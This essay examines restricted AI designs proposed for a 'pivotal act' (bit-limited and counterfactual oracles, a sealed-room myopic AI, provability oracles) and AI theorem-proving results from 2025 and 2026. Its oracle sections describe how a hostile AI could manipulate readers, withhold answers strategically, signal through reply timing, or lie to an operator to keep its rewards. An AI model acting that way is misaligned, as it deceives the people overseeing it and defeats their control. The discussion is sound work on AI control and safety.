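The estimate for the report is low because English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Storing the text uncompressed would take eight times as many bits.

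A small output can still be decisive. Suppose a pivotal act depended on one enzyme that nobody knew how to design. If it had 300 residues, like the protein in the table, its sequence would fit in two 160-character text messages. That is enough because the recipients already know how to make a protein from its sequence, and the protein folds by itself. Plans for a machine that requires entirely new tools would be much longer. But any size limit that lets the enzyme's sequence through also lets through a couple of sentences of English, which might be enough to manipulate somebody. Restricting the type of output helps, for example if the channel accepts only amino-acid letters and sends them straight to a synthesiser. People would still have to find out what the protein does before they used it.

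Many small answers also add up to a large one. Each residue is one of 20 possibilities, which fits within 5 bits, so 300 questions are enough to get the whole protein. The forum post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* describes a method that uses yes-or-no questions. People first ask whether any design that meets the specification is shorter than a certain length, and repeat this with different lengths until they know the shortest. Then they ask whether a design of that length begins with a 0, and work out the remaining bits in the same way. One reader objected that a one-bit answer would only show that a design existed. The post's author replied that the search recovers the complete design. At one question a minute, the virus genome in the table would take about seven and a half days.

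A count of the bits an oracle outputs has to include refusals. If the oracle may answer "yes", "no" or nothing, it has three options, which carry about 1.6 bits. The post describes refusals as potentially fatal to the scheme, because an AI could withhold some answers to steer people towards the questions it prefers. An AI could also signal through how long it takes to reply, so the post suggests waiting a fixed time before reading any answer.

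Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict how people may combine small answers. In their example, a question has 1,024 possible answers (10 bits), but only messages of up to 5 bits are safe. People could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If nobody can check the first half alone, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message. So they recommend questions that split into parts, where people can verify each part and settle its reward before asking for the next. People can't verify the first residue of an unknown protein this way, because whether it is right depends on the other 299. The rule therefore excludes the most obvious way to get a new design from an oracle limited to short messages. The post avoids this problem by having a program verify a proof of every answer, but this requires a mathematical specification of the design, and the author doesn't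 know whether anybody could write one for nanotechnology.

The safest questions are those where the oracle picks from a list of answers that people wrote themselves. Its pick can be very valuable. If exactly one of 1,000 candidate treatments works and each trial takes a month, testing them one at a time in random order would take about 42 years on average. A good oracle could identify the treatment in a 10-bit answer, and one trial would confirm it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest using an oracle to choose among research projects. People would fund the project it picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its project turned out than the random one.

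However, an oracle choosing from a list of human proposals can only select something people have already thought of. If every proposal is hopeless, it can only pick the best of them. The list also wouldn't contain the new concepts that Yudkowsky expects nanotechnology to need. People can get around this by defining the list with a rule, such as "every sequence of 300 amino acids". Almost all of the roughly 10³⁹⁰ proteins on that list are new to everybody, but choosing among them takes the full 1,300 bits. A computer could reduce the choice to 10 bits by drawing 1,000 proteins at random, but almost certainly none of them would be useful. A narrow channel can therefore deliver something both new and useful only if people have already narrowed the possibilities a great deal.

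Capping the number of bits also limits only what the system delivers, not how hard it had to search. A perfect analysis of chess would find that the opening position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, which is less than two bits, yet no existing computer could complete the search by brute force. A program can print a million digits of pi with very little computation. Yudkowsky's worry about short plans therefore applies here too, because a short answer may come from an extremely powerful mind. The limit does guarantee that a hostile oracle with 1,000 options can do no worse with one answer than the worst option on the list, assuming that people have counted every channel.

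Narrowing a system's outputs doesn't remove its models of people either. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that if their oracle has enough knowledge of people and how they will react, it could answer subtle questions, where people will recognise a good result only when they see it. A science-only system lacks this knowledge, so a system with both restrictions couldn't answer those questions, in addition to losing whatever each restriction removes alone.

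The builders of Hubinger's microscope AI train a model to predict some body of data, check that it isn't pursuing any goal, and then study its insides to learn what it has discovered about the data, rather than asking it for answers. This might work well if people need a small number of very good decisions. It wouldn't help with checking the records of ten million chips, because a human has to understand each thing the model has learned before anyone can use it.

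### Rewards that ignore the reader

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length, but it changes what earns the reward. Suppose people want to know what a company's share price will be in three months.

1. The oracle produces its answer, which nobody has read yet.
2. Usually, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
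3. Occasionally, a random "erasure" hides the answer from people permanently. An automatic system waits three months, records the actual price and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where F is the true price, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule that encourages honest estimates, such as −(F − o)². The oracle gets the highest expected reward by reporting the average price it expects in a world where nobody reads its answer. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because its reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer.

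Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people could read a prediction, it partly fulfilled itself, because the company then made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. If a company would have made 6 and the network predicted 6, the company made 7.8. The network learned only from cases where its prediction was erased, so it learned to predict what profits would have been without the prediction. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the others.

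People often want a forecast to change what happens. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a forecast of future risks should ideally lead its readers to prevent them. The paper proposes a variant in which the forecast is erased only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning.

The design rules out questions that a machine can't score. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody will test the treatment after an erasure. This is very awkward for a new invention, because an automatic system would have to build and test a design that no human is allowed to see. Learning may also be slow. If one answer in 100 is erased, the oracle needs 50,000 questions to get 500 it can learn from, and it can't learn from any of those until the outcome is known.

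Monitoring looks like a better use of the oracle. Inspectors who already visit randomly chosen data centres would provide the true answers, and the oracle could predict which of the remaining sites had undeclared chips. Armstrong and O'Rourke claim that their two designs would work for anything from weak predictors to superintelligences, and that people could get safe answers to many questions, but they don't claim that any of these answers would end the acute risk period.

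### A sealed room and a short episode

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) restrict both the AI's contact with the world and the length of its episodes. Their Boxed Myopic AI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the AI gets no reward for the remaining steps. Each episode also has a time limit.

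The AI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. Those rewards are fixed before anything it writes can affect the outside world, so taking over the world wouldn't increase them. It remembers earlier episodes and can learn a great deal about the world from what operators type. But it can't order an experiment, see the result and revise its answer within the same episode.

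In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions and the AI watches. The probability of this is proportional to how much the AI expects to learn, up to a maximum of 1, and it falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any margin, however small, there is a point after which the AI's expected reward never falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin. The proof assumes that the models the AI considers include a correct model of the world, which makes the algorithm impossible to run in practice, as Cohen and colleagues admit.

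They expect the algorithm to earn "vastly superhuman" reward because it draws the best possible conclusions from what it observes, and they suspect that no human comes close to learning everything they could from their own observations. They suggest that, given enough data about cancer, the AI could propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor was bad at studying cancer. This is speculation, and the theorem guarantees only human-level reward.

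The operator also has to judge each answer without leaving the room, so the AI learns to give answers that convince the operator, which may not be correct. In the forum discussion *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, called this the main problem with the system's competitiveness. He thought someone who relied on such a system would quickly fall behind people whose AI advisers were less restricted. Another commenter imagined asking the AI whether some symptoms required emergency treatment. If the true answer was yes, the AI would say no, because a worried operator would leave and its rewards would stop.

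Cohen accepted that the AI can only do tasks the operator can reward from inside the room. His paper suggests learning from failures. If people try a convincing proposal and it turns out to be wrong, they return knowing more, ask for another proposal, and in the next episode ask for the best argument against it. This seems reasonable, but it brings back the slow experiments the room was supposed to make unnecessary. If each real test takes three months, a two-year window allows eight attempts.

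In the discussion, Cohen also described an earlier idea. After reading the AI's answer, the operator would predict the answer to a randomly chosen question, and the AI would get its reward once someone had checked the prediction outside. This rewards answers that improve the operator's understanding. Cohen noticed that with a simple scoring rule, the AI would tell the operator to predict that every proposed drug will fail, since most do. He hoped a better rule would fix this, but said he didn't have much confidence in the approach.

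A short episode may not prevent long-term planning. Hubinger and Yudkowsky argued about this in the comments on *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), which Hubinger posted as evhub. Yudkowsky said that a nanosystem must have coherent effects over hours and days, so whatever designs it must reason about distant consequences, even if each of its parts is short-sighted. Hubinger agreed that the designer must reason this way, but he counts a system as myopic if it cares only about its next output, however far ahead it thinks to choose that output.

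Hubinger's example is an AI that tries to output whatever an enormous tree of people would answer, where each person can consult others below them. The AI would reason about the distant future whenever the people would, but it would have no reason of its own to deceive anybody. One commenter, giving what he thought Yudkowsky would say, replied that an imitation good enough to copy the tree's useful planning would also copy any deception in it, and that a worse one would copy neither. Hubinger answered that the AI should imitate only something that wouldn't deceive people.

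He seems right that a short horizon for rewards doesn't have to shorten the system's plans. But he suspected that imitating the tree wouldn't be powerful enough for a pivotal act. He suggested stronger objectives, one of which has the AI look for the hypothesis that best combines the tree's prior judgement with the evidence. He thought this would probably still be safe for a myopic system, but he didn't show that it would be enough to design a nanosystem.

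## Systems that only prove theorems

An AI that only proves theorems is restricted in several ways: its problems come from mathematics, it needs no contact with the world while it works, and a small program can check its proofs even if no human understands them. If such a system could perform a pivotal act, people wouldn't need most of the riskier designs. The idea has become easier to judge because in 2026 AI systems began to settle mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

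### The provability oracle

The narrowest version is the ZF provability oracle, which only establishes whether a statement follows from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF). Operators write a statement in a formal language, and an AI in a sealed box searches for a proof. A checking program then outputs 1 if every line of the proof follows from the axioms or earlier lines, and 0 otherwise. The operators destroy the proof without reading it, so they learn a single bit.

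People arrive at this design by restricting the AI further in response to each objection. If an AI may only answer questions, its answers could still manipulate the reader. If it may only say which of two policies is better, a hostile AI can recommend the worse one. If it may only prove theorems, it can't change whether the axioms imply a statement or get a false proof past a correct checker, so it can only fail to supply a proof.

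A 0 is therefore ambiguous, since the statement may have no proof, or the AI may have missed or withheld one. Better engineering can't fully remove this ambiguity. As *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* explains, a perfect provability oracle, even one limited to the axioms of whole-number arithmetic, could determine whether any given computer program ever stops. You would ask it whether the axioms prove that the program stops after some number of steps. If the program does stop, a proof exists that lists every step, so a "no" would mean that the program runs forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case. Any real oracle must therefore leave some questions unanswered, and people can't always distinguish inability from refusal.

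Critics of the oracle usually say that it might well be safe but would be useless. Yudkowsky denies that it is pivotal, and in the Arbital passage quoted in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* he sees "nothing obviously game-changing" even about an oracle specialised for alignment work. Alignment researchers very rarely have an exact theorem in mind and need only to know whether it can be proved. MIRI's researchers spend most of their time thinking up the theorems, and one estimate from MIRI's side of the debate was that if they had always had such an oracle, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, while their own would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month.

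People could let the AI suggest theorems as well. It might propose a framework for a safe AI and prove that the framework has some desirable property. But the AI would then choose the framework, and proving that it has one property doesn't rule out a trap involving another.

### Getting a whole solution from single bits

The method of extracting a design through yes-or-no questions is easiest to follow with a small number. Suppose people want the smaller factor of 221. It can't exceed the square root, which is about 14.9, so it has at most four binary digits. Four questions are enough to find them:

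1. Does 221 have a factor from 8 to 15? Yes, so the first digit is 1.
2. Does it have one from 12 to 15? Yes, so the second digit is 1.
3. Is 14 or 15 a factor? No, so the third digit is 0.
4. Is 13 a factor? Yes, so the last digit is 1.

The binary digits 1101 mean 13, and 221 is 13 × 17. On the third question, the AI's failure to return a proof doesn't prove that the answer is no. People should also submit the opposite statement, that neither 14 nor 15 divides 221, and accept the "no" only once the checker has passed a proof of it.

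Letting the AI print the answer would be simpler, and for 221 it would be harmless, but a specification for a machine may have many solutions. If a billion designs satisfy it, an AI that can pick any of them controls about 30 bits of the output, and it could pick one with a flaw that the specification doesn't exclude. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* avoids this by requiring the shortest solution or, if several are equally short, the first of them alphabetically. Only one solution meets this requirement, so the AI can't choose among designs.

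The AI must now prove that no shorter design works, and an ordinary proof of this might be far longer than the design itself. The post therefore uses interactive proofs, in which a simple verifying program asks a powerful prover unpredictable questions. In a standard illustration, a friend tells a colour-blind man that two balls have different colours. The man holds them behind his back, secretly swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours were the same, the friend could only guess, and would guess right twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers, the man can therefore be almost certain that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

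Computer scientists have proved that a fast verifier using random questions can check the answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. The class includes perfect play in many board games and finding the alphabetically first of the shortest designs.

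The method is therefore logically sound, but it may not be practical. The author doesn't know how much extra work the prover would have to do, and says the protocol might be too difficult even for an advanced AI or might slow a careful team down too much. To guard against strategic refusals, the author suggests running several AIs on problems of different difficulty, or deciding in advance which question will follow each possible answer. Deciding the questions in advance would require people to already have a fairly detailed plan for the pivotal act, and the author concedes that they may not be able to come up with one.

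### Yudkowsky's conditional

In a September 2021 conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether his views ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. They didn't, and Yudkowsky said that if an AI could perform a pivotal act just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to humans, this "would immediately trump everything else" as a line of research. He added that he still wouldn't know how to build such an AI safely.

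His example was the ABC conjecture, a problem about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum, which he thought was only mildly out of human reach. He imagined aliens who would trade an aligned superintelligence for a machine-checkable proof of it. He thought people would then have a plausible but uncertain way to save the world. They could try to build a system that memorised huge numbers of fairly shallow proof patterns by practising against itself and made up for its lack of understanding by searching very deeply.

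Yudkowsky gave several reasons why a superhuman prover might not have to be an agent. Human mathematicians pursue goals when they prove small results on the way to larger ones, and a machine would also need something to direct its search, but a fixed outer program might be enough. AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, has such a program. In a prover, a neural network would generate promising steps and the outer program would select which to explore. The outer program might be powerful without being able to reflect on itself. Pure mathematics also doesn't describe the physical world, so the prover wouldn't have to form hypotheses about it or plan experiments, as a scientist does. Nor would the prover have to produce anything that humans find convincing.

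Yudkowsky didn't think theorem provers would be harmless at every level of ability. People do mathematics with mental equipment they also use to make handaxes and deal with each other, so an AI that became good enough at mathematics might also become good at manipulation. He expected this to happen later with theorem proving than with most other tasks. Ngo suspected that people overestimate how closely abilities are linked, because they tend to lump abilities together when they don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed that people do this. Ngo was also imagining a more useful system than Yudkowsky's shallow prover, one that understands mathematics more deeply than any human but understands little else.

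### What a formal statement leaves out

Neither of them named a theorem whose proof would save the world. The obvious candidates are problems in computer science and economics that people can already state with some precision. A prover can settle the precisely stated part of each problem, but the difficulty lies in the assumptions.

A prover could supply software with a proof that it meets its specification. If governments agreed that data centres must report any large training run, for example, it could supply a monitoring program and a proof that the program flags every run above the limit in a centre's records. But the proof would cover only the records. If the owner split one run into twenty small ones or disconnected the meter, the program would miss it, even though the theorem would still be true. Governments could add conditions to the specification, but only against tricks they had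 thought of. People make mistakes even with very simple specifications. If they ask for a program that always prints a list in alphabetical order, but forget to require that the list contain the names they put in, a program that always prints an empty list meets the specification.

People can often state a problem about algorithms completely, for example by asking for a method that solves every puzzle of a given type within a set number of steps. It is harder to see how a solution would end the acute risk period. A faster algorithm doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, and might help them. It may also be useless in practice. A puzzle with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ possible solutions. An algorithm that needed only 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would be an enormous theoretical improvement, but for 1,000 variables it would still need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take about 40,000 years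 on a computer that performs a billion billion steps per second.

Mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good result, seems closer to the political problem. Suppose a government values secretly building a forbidden AI at 10 units and would lose 50 if caught. It can expect to lose by cheating if the inspectors catch more than 20% of cheaters. A prover could find the cheapest inspection scheme that reaches this rate under given assumptions, but it couldn't establish that the gain is really 10. If the government believes the AI would be worth 1,000, it expects to gain by cheating even if the inspectors always catch it.

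*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* assesses a similar list of uses. Designing software and hardware to a specification is "pretty clearly possible, but probably not pivotal". Designing nanotechnology would clearly be pivotal, if anybody could specify it. A third use, which might be pivotal, is to replace neural networks with equally capable programs that humans can understand, so that people could build a safe AI for one task. The specification would have to define mathematically what humans can understand, which is a fact about human psychology.

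This argument doesn't rule out a pivotal theorem. Physical laws are mathematical, and it may be possible to precisely specify one component of a molecular machine. But a specification for nanosystems that melt every GPU and harm nothing else would have to define "harm" and describe the entire outdoor environment.

### A plan to buy monitoring

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, by a forum user called azsantosk, tries to get around this problem by using the prover to fund human action, so that no single theorem has to be pivotal. The prover would help its owners earn perhaps $100 billion or more from formally defined problems in fields such as finance, mechanism design, materials science and nuclear energy. They would spend the money on an international organisation that watches for dangerous AI research, tries to persuade researchers to stop, and builds support for international bans.

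The author compares the cost with the annual budgets of the NSA and the CIA, given as $10 billion and $15 billion. On those figures, $100 billion would fund both agencies for four years. A new agency might also be more efficient, because it would have one purpose and technically skilled leaders. The author claims that it would have none of the usual problems with bureaucracy and political influence, which seems too optimistic for an organisation that must get governments to enforce its bans.

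The plan is weakest on the bans themselves, which the author admits to having thought much less about. A prover contributes almost nothing to securing them. The organisation would need recognition as the legitimate authority on dangerous AI. It would persuade the few states with major projects to hold back, and arrange for manufacturers to supply certain advanced chips only to closely monitored cloud companies, so that lone inventors couldn't eventually build dangerous systems.

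One commenter objected that these were really two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it. Many clever people already look for ways to make money with AI, the commenter said, and the funding seemed more likely to come from a very rich person or a government. The author agreed, and noted that a rich backer could start immediately, without waiting for the AI. If the plan is meant to show what a prover adds, this concession weakens it. Another commenter warned that people would try to steal an AI that earned so much. The author would keep it in a shielded room without an internet connection, and thought that only a state would have much chance of stealing it. But powerful states are among the parties that the organisation has to restrain.

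### AI mathematics in 2025 and 2026

When these proposals appeared, an AI that could prove important new theorems was hypothetical. It still seemed some way off in October 2025, when an OpenAI manager mistakenly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that the keeper of the list of Erdős problems didn't know about.

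Progress was then very fast. In May 2026, OpenAI shared an unreleased model's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, and in August it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used other people's recent ideas without proper citation. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and check it.

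On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 research problems because its models were scoring too close to the maximum on benchmarks for those to be useful. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure and took on average as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The exceptions included a result on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

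Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI claims complete solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. Results on 372 of 4,000 problems would be a success rate of about 9%. Leech and colleagues call that insanely impressive, though it is well below the 45% in an earlier announcement. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

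Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

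A Lean proof can also differ from the written argument it accompanies. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) quotes Hansen as thinking that the code accurately reflects a different solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. This is a mild case of the trouble with specifications, and it arose even though mathematicians are unusually good at saying exactly what they mean.

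The closest thing so far to a provability oracle came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A person who looked at one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to see them all. Alpöge didn't publish a readable version, because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

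The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics certified both the proof and the formal statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers, two of which come with proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. They also used an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Lean can't establish that the theorem at the top of the file really is the Riemann hypothesis, so people still had to do that.

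So people can now use a proof that nobody has read and have good reason to believe it. This supports the technical half of the proposals fairly well. It also fits Ngo and Yudkowsky's shared expectation in 2021 that superhuman theorem proving might be possible before an AI could take over the world. In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky predicted that once AI can do a kind of thinking at all, it will soon do more of it than the whole human species. Hundreds of results in one day look like a step in that direction.

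The results provide much less evidence about whether a restricted prover can be this good. Yudkowsky described a shallow system that learned proof patterns through self-play and did nothing else, while Ngo described one that might understand only mathematics. Claude is a general-purpose model that also holds conversations and writes software, and OpenAI describes its system as a frontier model. Alpöge also steered Claude towards a promising approach. Nobody has shown that a developer could remove a model's general abilities and keep its mathematical ability.

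### What the results have changed

None of these theorems has brought the acute risk period closer to its end. The Riemann hypothesis was the standard example of a question that an oracle could answer without saving anyone. Its proof confirms a large body of mathematics that people had derived by assuming it was true, but has no immediate practical applications, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

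In a result from 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that no algorithm can solve certain logical puzzles much faster than by trying an exponentially growing number of possibilities. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI rivendica tre scoperte scientifiche, c’è anche Kakeya* reports that the reviewers include two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999. If the disproof is correct, people will have to reconsider how quickly computers can do many tasks. But a disproof doesn't guarantee an algorithm fast enough to use, and nobody has suggested how such an algorithm would stop a dangerous AI project.

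Opaque proofs can help other mathematicians. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said that the Hodge result had spared him some technical difficulties, although he didn't know whether anybody understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). This benefit is the kind of contribution to a large pool that Arbital had in mind.

The effects on money and politics may be larger. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* warned that if people learned of such an oracle, they would probably invest more in making AI capable. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), written by a mathematician, suggests that the results could help OpenAI before its planned stock market launch, where it reportedly hopes for a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. If so, mathematical ability is already attracting the sort of money that azsantosk wanted, but for a company that builds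 frontier AI. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticising how OpenAI had announced the Navier–Stokes result, and OpenAI consulted a newly formed independent advisory group before the October release. Outside experts thus gained some influence because an AI had impressed them, though so far they have used it to ask for better citations and more openness about methods.

A few months of results don't establish that theorem proving can't be pivotal. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the company didn't choose its 4,000 problems for their effect on the danger from AI. Some of the questions were very specialised or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had posed them. OpenAI didn't respond when asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI may be starting to think up theorems, a job that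 alignment researchers said an oracle would leave to them. It would then also be choosing what people learn, and the provability oracle is safe only because the AI doesn't make that choice.

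## Science from fixed data and simulation

The acts that depend least on governments require an AI to know how physical things behave, and a theorem prover can't supply that knowledge. But people have already published an enormous number of measurements, and they know the equations that govern atoms. An AI that studied only these wouldn't need a laboratory, but it isn't clear how much it could invent.

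### From mathematics to engineering

In September 2021, after discussing theorem proving with Yudkowsky, Ngo proposed an AI that solves scientific problems. Yudkowsky asked him why this would be thornier, and Ngo guessed that humans would have to understand and judge the results and that science takes a lot of real-world knowledge. Yudkowsky accepted both reasons, but he described the second as the AI having to invent hypotheses about the real world, which requires it to model that world in the first place. He added that scientists usually also have to design experiments, which takes planning because they must look for a set-up whose outcome depends on which hypothesis is true.

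Together with what they said about building things, this gives a ladder of four rungs.

| Rung | Example | What the AI must add | How people check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | Prove a conjecture | A search for proof steps | A program checks the proof |
| Analysis of data that others collected | Find a new particle in a collider's records | Hypotheses about what caused the data | They judge the explanation, or try it on data they held back |
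| Choosing experiments | Decide which collisions to record next | A plan for getting information | They run the experiment |
| Engineering | Design a new kind of machine | A design that has the intended effect in the world | They build it |

Ngo saw modelling the world as a matter of degree, ranging from physics equations that are barely separable from mathematics to people running around in bodies. A file of results from the Large Hadron Collider seemed to him very different from the sights and sounds reaching a body the AI controls. Yudkowsky agreed that studying only observations the AI had no part in producing might be less dangerous than active science, though more dangerous than mathematics. He warned that training might produce an active scientist by accident, if that happened to be a simple way to do the job. He also said, "There is no pivotal act which uses only that cognitive capability."

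A few minutes later Yudkowsky said only that he couldn't see any such act, which is a weaker claim and probably the fairer one to judge him by. Monitoring is a possible counterexample, because an AI that reads data centres' records for signs of hidden chips analyses data that others collected and doesn't have to design anything. He objected to monitoring mostly on political grounds, so his claim is most convincing for acts that depend on an invention and need nobody's consent.

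An AI on the second rung depends on what people thought to record. If two theories agree about every measurement in the archive, no amount of analysis can separate them, but a new measurement on which they disagree could. Human scientists could take over the upper rungs by running experiments and bringing back the results, but each round would take calendar time. The AI would also receive observations that its own answers had helped to cause, so it would no longer be entirely on the second rung.

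### Designing a nanosystem

Nanosystems are the hard case, whether they are meant to destroy GPUs or do something gentler. In 2020, AlphaFold came close to solving the problem of predicting a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids, which biologists had worked on for about fifty years. This is relevant to nanotechnology because proteins are the machinery of living cells, but Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed in their later conversation that AlphaFold accomplishes only a very small part of the work nanotechnology requires.

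AlphaFold takes a protein's sequence and predicts its shape. A designer of nanosystems starts with a task and has to decide what parts the machine should have, how it gets energy and instructions, and what happens when it is exposed to heat, water and dirt. AlphaFold can't represent most of these questions.

Ngo compared nanosystems to cars, which have thousands of parts that each do a specific thing. He thought that the deep principles behind engines weren't crucial to building early ones. Yudkowsky replied that engineers had to understand quantities of heat before steam engines worked, and that this didn't happen until the mathematics existed. This overstates the history. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines. But Newcomen developed his engine by trial and error, which an AI without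 a laboratory can't do. Inventors who manage with little theory can usually do so because they can tinker, so Ngo's view of engines suggests that an AI with only data would be at a disadvantage.

The new concepts that Yudkowsky expected nanosystems to require could be equations or other abstractions. In the 18th century, for example, the chemist Joseph Black distinguished heat from temperature, which explained why melting ice absorbs so much heat without getting warmer. People already had thermometers, but they wouldn't have learned this from more readings alone.

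When Ngo asked which mental steps were necessary, Yudkowsky listed discarding generalisations that had governed one's earlier answers and even questions, finding new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. The AI would have to do this in fields where a billion simulated training examples would cost too much to produce. He thought anything so capable would probably notice that the world contains humans.

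Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but expected people to find increasingly clever ways to use narrow systems, such as training another one to help if there weren't enough simulations. Yudkowsky thought this was circular, because people with too few samples to train an AI on nanosystems also have too few to train an AI that generates more samples. For comparison, DeepMind trained AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 protein structures, which laboratories had measured over several decades, while nobody has a single working example of the nanosystems Yudkowsky described.

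Another route is to train a general model on scientific papers until it produces credible hypotheses about nanotechnology. Ngo said one step in this seemed quite magical to him. Yudkowsky didn't rule out that such training could succeed, but he thought a system that got that far would probably no longer be shallow enough to be safe.

### How much a strong reasoner can infer

The shortage of samples may be a problem mostly for current training methods, which need many. Yudkowsky has argued that a good enough reasoner needs surprisingly few. His 2007 essay *Einstein's Arrogance* recounts how someone asked Einstein how he would have reacted if the 1919 eclipse observations had contradicted general relativity. Einstein said he would have felt sorry for God, because the theory was correct.

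Yudkowsky thinks Einstein was entitled to this confidence. Suppose there are 100 million possible theories and each bit of evidence halves the number still in contention. Picking out the right one takes about 27 bits, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A physicist needs nearly all of this evidence just to think of the right theory rather than some other one. Ten more bits would then raise the odds in its favour from roughly even to more than 1,000 to 1. So by the time Einstein had good reason to consider general relativity, he was already close to having good reason to believe it, and he needed little further evidence from the eclipse.

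Einstein was also working more or less on the second rung. Other people had measured the speed of light and the orbit of Mercury, and had shown that different materials fall at the same rate. He did none of this experimental work himself, but his theory went far beyond what anyone else had drawn from the results.

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* goes much further. A human race with an average IQ of 140 receives a few frames of a picture from another universe and spends the long gaps between them thinking. They work out the physics of the senders' world, realise that the senders are simulating them, and eventually design self-assembling machines that work in the outer world the first time somebody there mixes the ingredients. Yudkowsky also claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame,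 although it might still prefer Newton's theory.

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal disputed this in a 2023 essay on the falling apple, arguing that a few frames can't single out general relativity because much simpler laws fit them equally well. The size of relativity's corrections supports this argument. At the Earth's surface, they change Newton's predictions by roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre over a one-metre fall. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the effect is about a million times too small to see.

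Counting raw bits can therefore be misleading. One uncompressed colour frame from an old webcam, at 640 by 480 pixels, holds about 7.4 million bits, far more than the 27 that Yudkowsky's example required. Nearly all of those bits describe the apple's colour and the lighting. Observations support one theory over its rivals only where the theories predict visibly different things, and Einstein's and Newton's theories do so for Mercury's orbit but not for a falling apple.

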